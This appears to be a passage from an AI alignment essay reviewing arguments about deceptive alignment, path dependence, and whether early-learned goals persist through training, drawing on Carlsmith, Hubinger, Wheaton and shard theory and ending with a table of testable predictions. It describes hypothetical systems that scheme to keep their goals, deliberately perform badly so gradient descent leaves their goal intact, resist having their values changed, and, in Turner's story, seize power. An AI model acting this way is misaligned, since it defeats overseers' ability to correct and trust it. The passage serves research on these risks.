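Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the objection that if almost any long-term goal would lead a system to behave well in training, its particular goal has no effect on its reward. Gradient descent could turn a system that wants paperclips into one that wants staples, and both would behave perfectly in training. The system would keep scheming while its early goal changed. A system that foresaw this change might also see no reason to behave well.

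Another objection is that scheming uses computation that could go to the task. A schemer has to think about training and watch for opportunities to act on its own goals, while a system that has its designers' goals does not. If this difference affects reward, training will favour the honest system. Hubinger and colleagues reply that the extra computation could be small on complex tasks, and that a schemer may be a local optimum that training can't easily leave.

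A system might also protect its goal by sabotaging its own performance. Carlsmith describes a policy of checking whether the goal is still paperclips and, if it isn't, performing badly and losing reward, so that gradient descent avoids changing the goal. The policy would have to react to tiny changes in the goal, and gradient descent could remove the policy itself. Carlsmith thinks making this work would be hard for any system that isn't wildly superhuman.

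### High and low path dependence

These arguments all assume that what a system learns first affects how it turns out. Hubinger treats this as an open question in his talk and considers two extremes. With high path dependence, similar training runs can produce very different models, depending on the route each takes, whereas with low path dependence they all reach essentially the same simple solution.

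Hubinger found evidence for both high and low path dependence. On the high side, copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned on the same data, sometimes handled new tasks very differently, and reinforcement learning often succeeds in one run and fails in the next. On the low side, networks trained on arithmetic can spend a long time apparently learning nothing useful and then arrive at the exact algorithm. Mingard and colleagues also found that gradient descent reaches a given solution about as often as random sampling of weights would. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence. None of this evidence directly concerns curricula, because runs that differ by chance show only that training can reach several endpoints, not that an easy stage determines which one it reaches.

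Hubinger compares the possible endpoints using Buck Shlegeris's analogy of three people who follow the Bible perfectly. One shares God's values, another wants to do whatever the Bible says, and a third has plans of his own but fears hell. Similarly, a system could have the intended goal built in, aim at whatever it understands the designers to want, or do what they want because it serves a different goal.

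If training is highly path-dependent, the order of learning decides which kind of goal the system ends up with. Training builds in the intended goal only if it perfects the system's proxies before the system understands its training, which Hubinger thinks is very unlikely for a complex goal. If understanding comes first, the system knows more about what training rewards than its proxies reflect, and gradient descent can close this gap in two ways. It can make the system aim at what it now understands, but that aim has to be exactly right. A duckling's aim is less exact, since it follows the first thing it sees, which is usually but not always its mother. Gradient descent can also extend the old proxies into long-term goals, after which the system works out for itself that behaving as training rewards serves those goals. Hubinger considers this the shorter route. In that case, the goal that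 survives is whichever proxy the system happened to pick up early.

Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, is far more sceptical. He argues that deceptive alignment depends on four separate properties, including goal-directed behaviour. He also expects developers to aim for models that follow directions within ethical limits, and to rely heavily on pretraining. If so, a model may have a good concept of following directions before it has any long-term goal, and fine-tuning could then train it to follow directions without having to displace an earlier goal. Hubinger himself guessed that pretraining alone would not produce deception, because predicting text is such a simple objective. He was less sure what would happen when fine-tuning added a complicated one.

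Hubinger still expects deception with low path dependence, but for a different reason. He argues that any long-term goal will lead a system to do what training rewards, so a deceptive system's goal can have a very short description, while the description of the intended goal gets longer as the task gets more complex. This difference in length may be small, because a deceptive system must already represent what training rewards, and a goal that refers to that representation could have a short description too.

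Even if he is right, this case does not support the claim that early goals persist. The system ends up with whatever goal is simplest, so an early goal survives only if it is the simplest. Carlsmith similarly notes that the path training takes may not matter if gradient descent favours or disfavours schemers in a direct comparison with other models.

Large models may end up similar whatever curriculum they are trained on. Experiments in which the order of training hardly changed final accuracy suggest this, but models with equal accuracy could still have different preferences.

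### Early stages as a chance to instil good values

Persistence would be good if the early goal were good. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory builds on this possibility. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022) describes their view that human values are influences on decisions ("shards") that past rewards have formed and particular situations activate. For example, seeing a friend smile is rewarding, which strengthens the thoughts that led there, such as deciding to meet the friend. Pope's interview with the podcast AXRP (2023) presents the theory as a view of AI training that stresses its similarities to human learning within a lifetime.

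Turner, writing as TurnTrout, tells a detailed story of how a designer might use this. The aim is a system that values diamonds, which stand in for human values because they are simpler. (In the story the system also seizes power and kills everyone, which Turner accepts because the exercise tests only whether a chosen value can last.) Training begins with a model that has already learned about the world and has a concept of diamonds. It then goes roughly as follows:

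1. The designer rewards the system for approaching a diamond and penalises it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects.
2. A curriculum of harder tasks follows, from walking to chess to mazes, with a diamond and a reward at the end of each.
3. The system becomes able to reflect on its own training. If it still values diamonds mostly, it sees that losing this value would mean fewer diamonds, and it acts to prevent that.

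The first step has to come early, while the system knows nothing about training and so can't fake its response. Turner calls updates made at this stage "honest". In the second step, the concept of diamonds keeps leading to reward, so gradient starvation limits the learning of any competing concept.

Like the pessimistic argument, Turner's story requires that the early value survive a great deal of later learning, and that the system become able to protect the value before that learning erodes it. Turner doesn't need the goal to be stored in one distinct place, since shards can be messy, and he uses distinguishing situations to avoid the pessimistic argument's first premise.

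The third premise differs most, because a harmful proxy has to survive without support from later rewards, whereas Turner's designer rewards the good value at every stage. Good values could therefore last under training that would remove a bad proxy. But if every task ends with a diamond, then finishing tasks, gaining power and pleasing the designer also precede reward, and these could become strong values too. Turner expects some of them to form and hopes that the value placed on diamonds will dominate.

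Soares, in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, doubts that an early diamond goal would persist. He expects training to produce a mixture of goals for things correlated with diamonds, and thinks the future that best satisfies this mixture would probably contain something other than diamonds. A published reply argues that a strong diamond shard would make the system reject any plan that yields no diamonds. That argument is convincing if the shard is strong when the system starts to reflect, but Soares disputes that it would be. Turner lists much of this as unsolved, including how to ensure that the right concept forms and that other shards don't remove it. He notes that the early steps come long before any dangerous ability, so researchers can study them in present systems.

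### Observations that would test the premises

Each premise leads to a different prediction, so evidence for one does not necessarily support the others. The last two rows concern the stronger argument and the role of training order.

| Claim | More likely if | Less likely if |
|---|---|---|
| Easy stages teach proxies | Agents learn proxies even when several per cent of easy levels are distinguishing | A small share of such levels works across many tasks, including ones with complex goals |
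| Proxies become goals | An agent whose usual route is blocked finds a new one to the same proxy, and editing one internal representation redirects its plans | Training away the behaviour in one setting leaves unrelated habits in others |
| Later training exerts little pressure | The preference stops fading although distinguishing levels continue | It keeps fading until it matches that of an agent that had no easy stage |
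| Ability outruns correction | Saved copies can describe what training rewards while the old preference is still strong | The preference has gone by the time they can do so |
| Systems guard their goals | Of two matched copies, the one that can tell when it is in training keeps its early goal longer | Both goals change equally, or the goal drifts while good behaviour continues |
| Order shapes the final goal | Reversing the order of the same data changes preferences across many random seeds, and more so in larger models | The difference shrinks as models grow or train longer |
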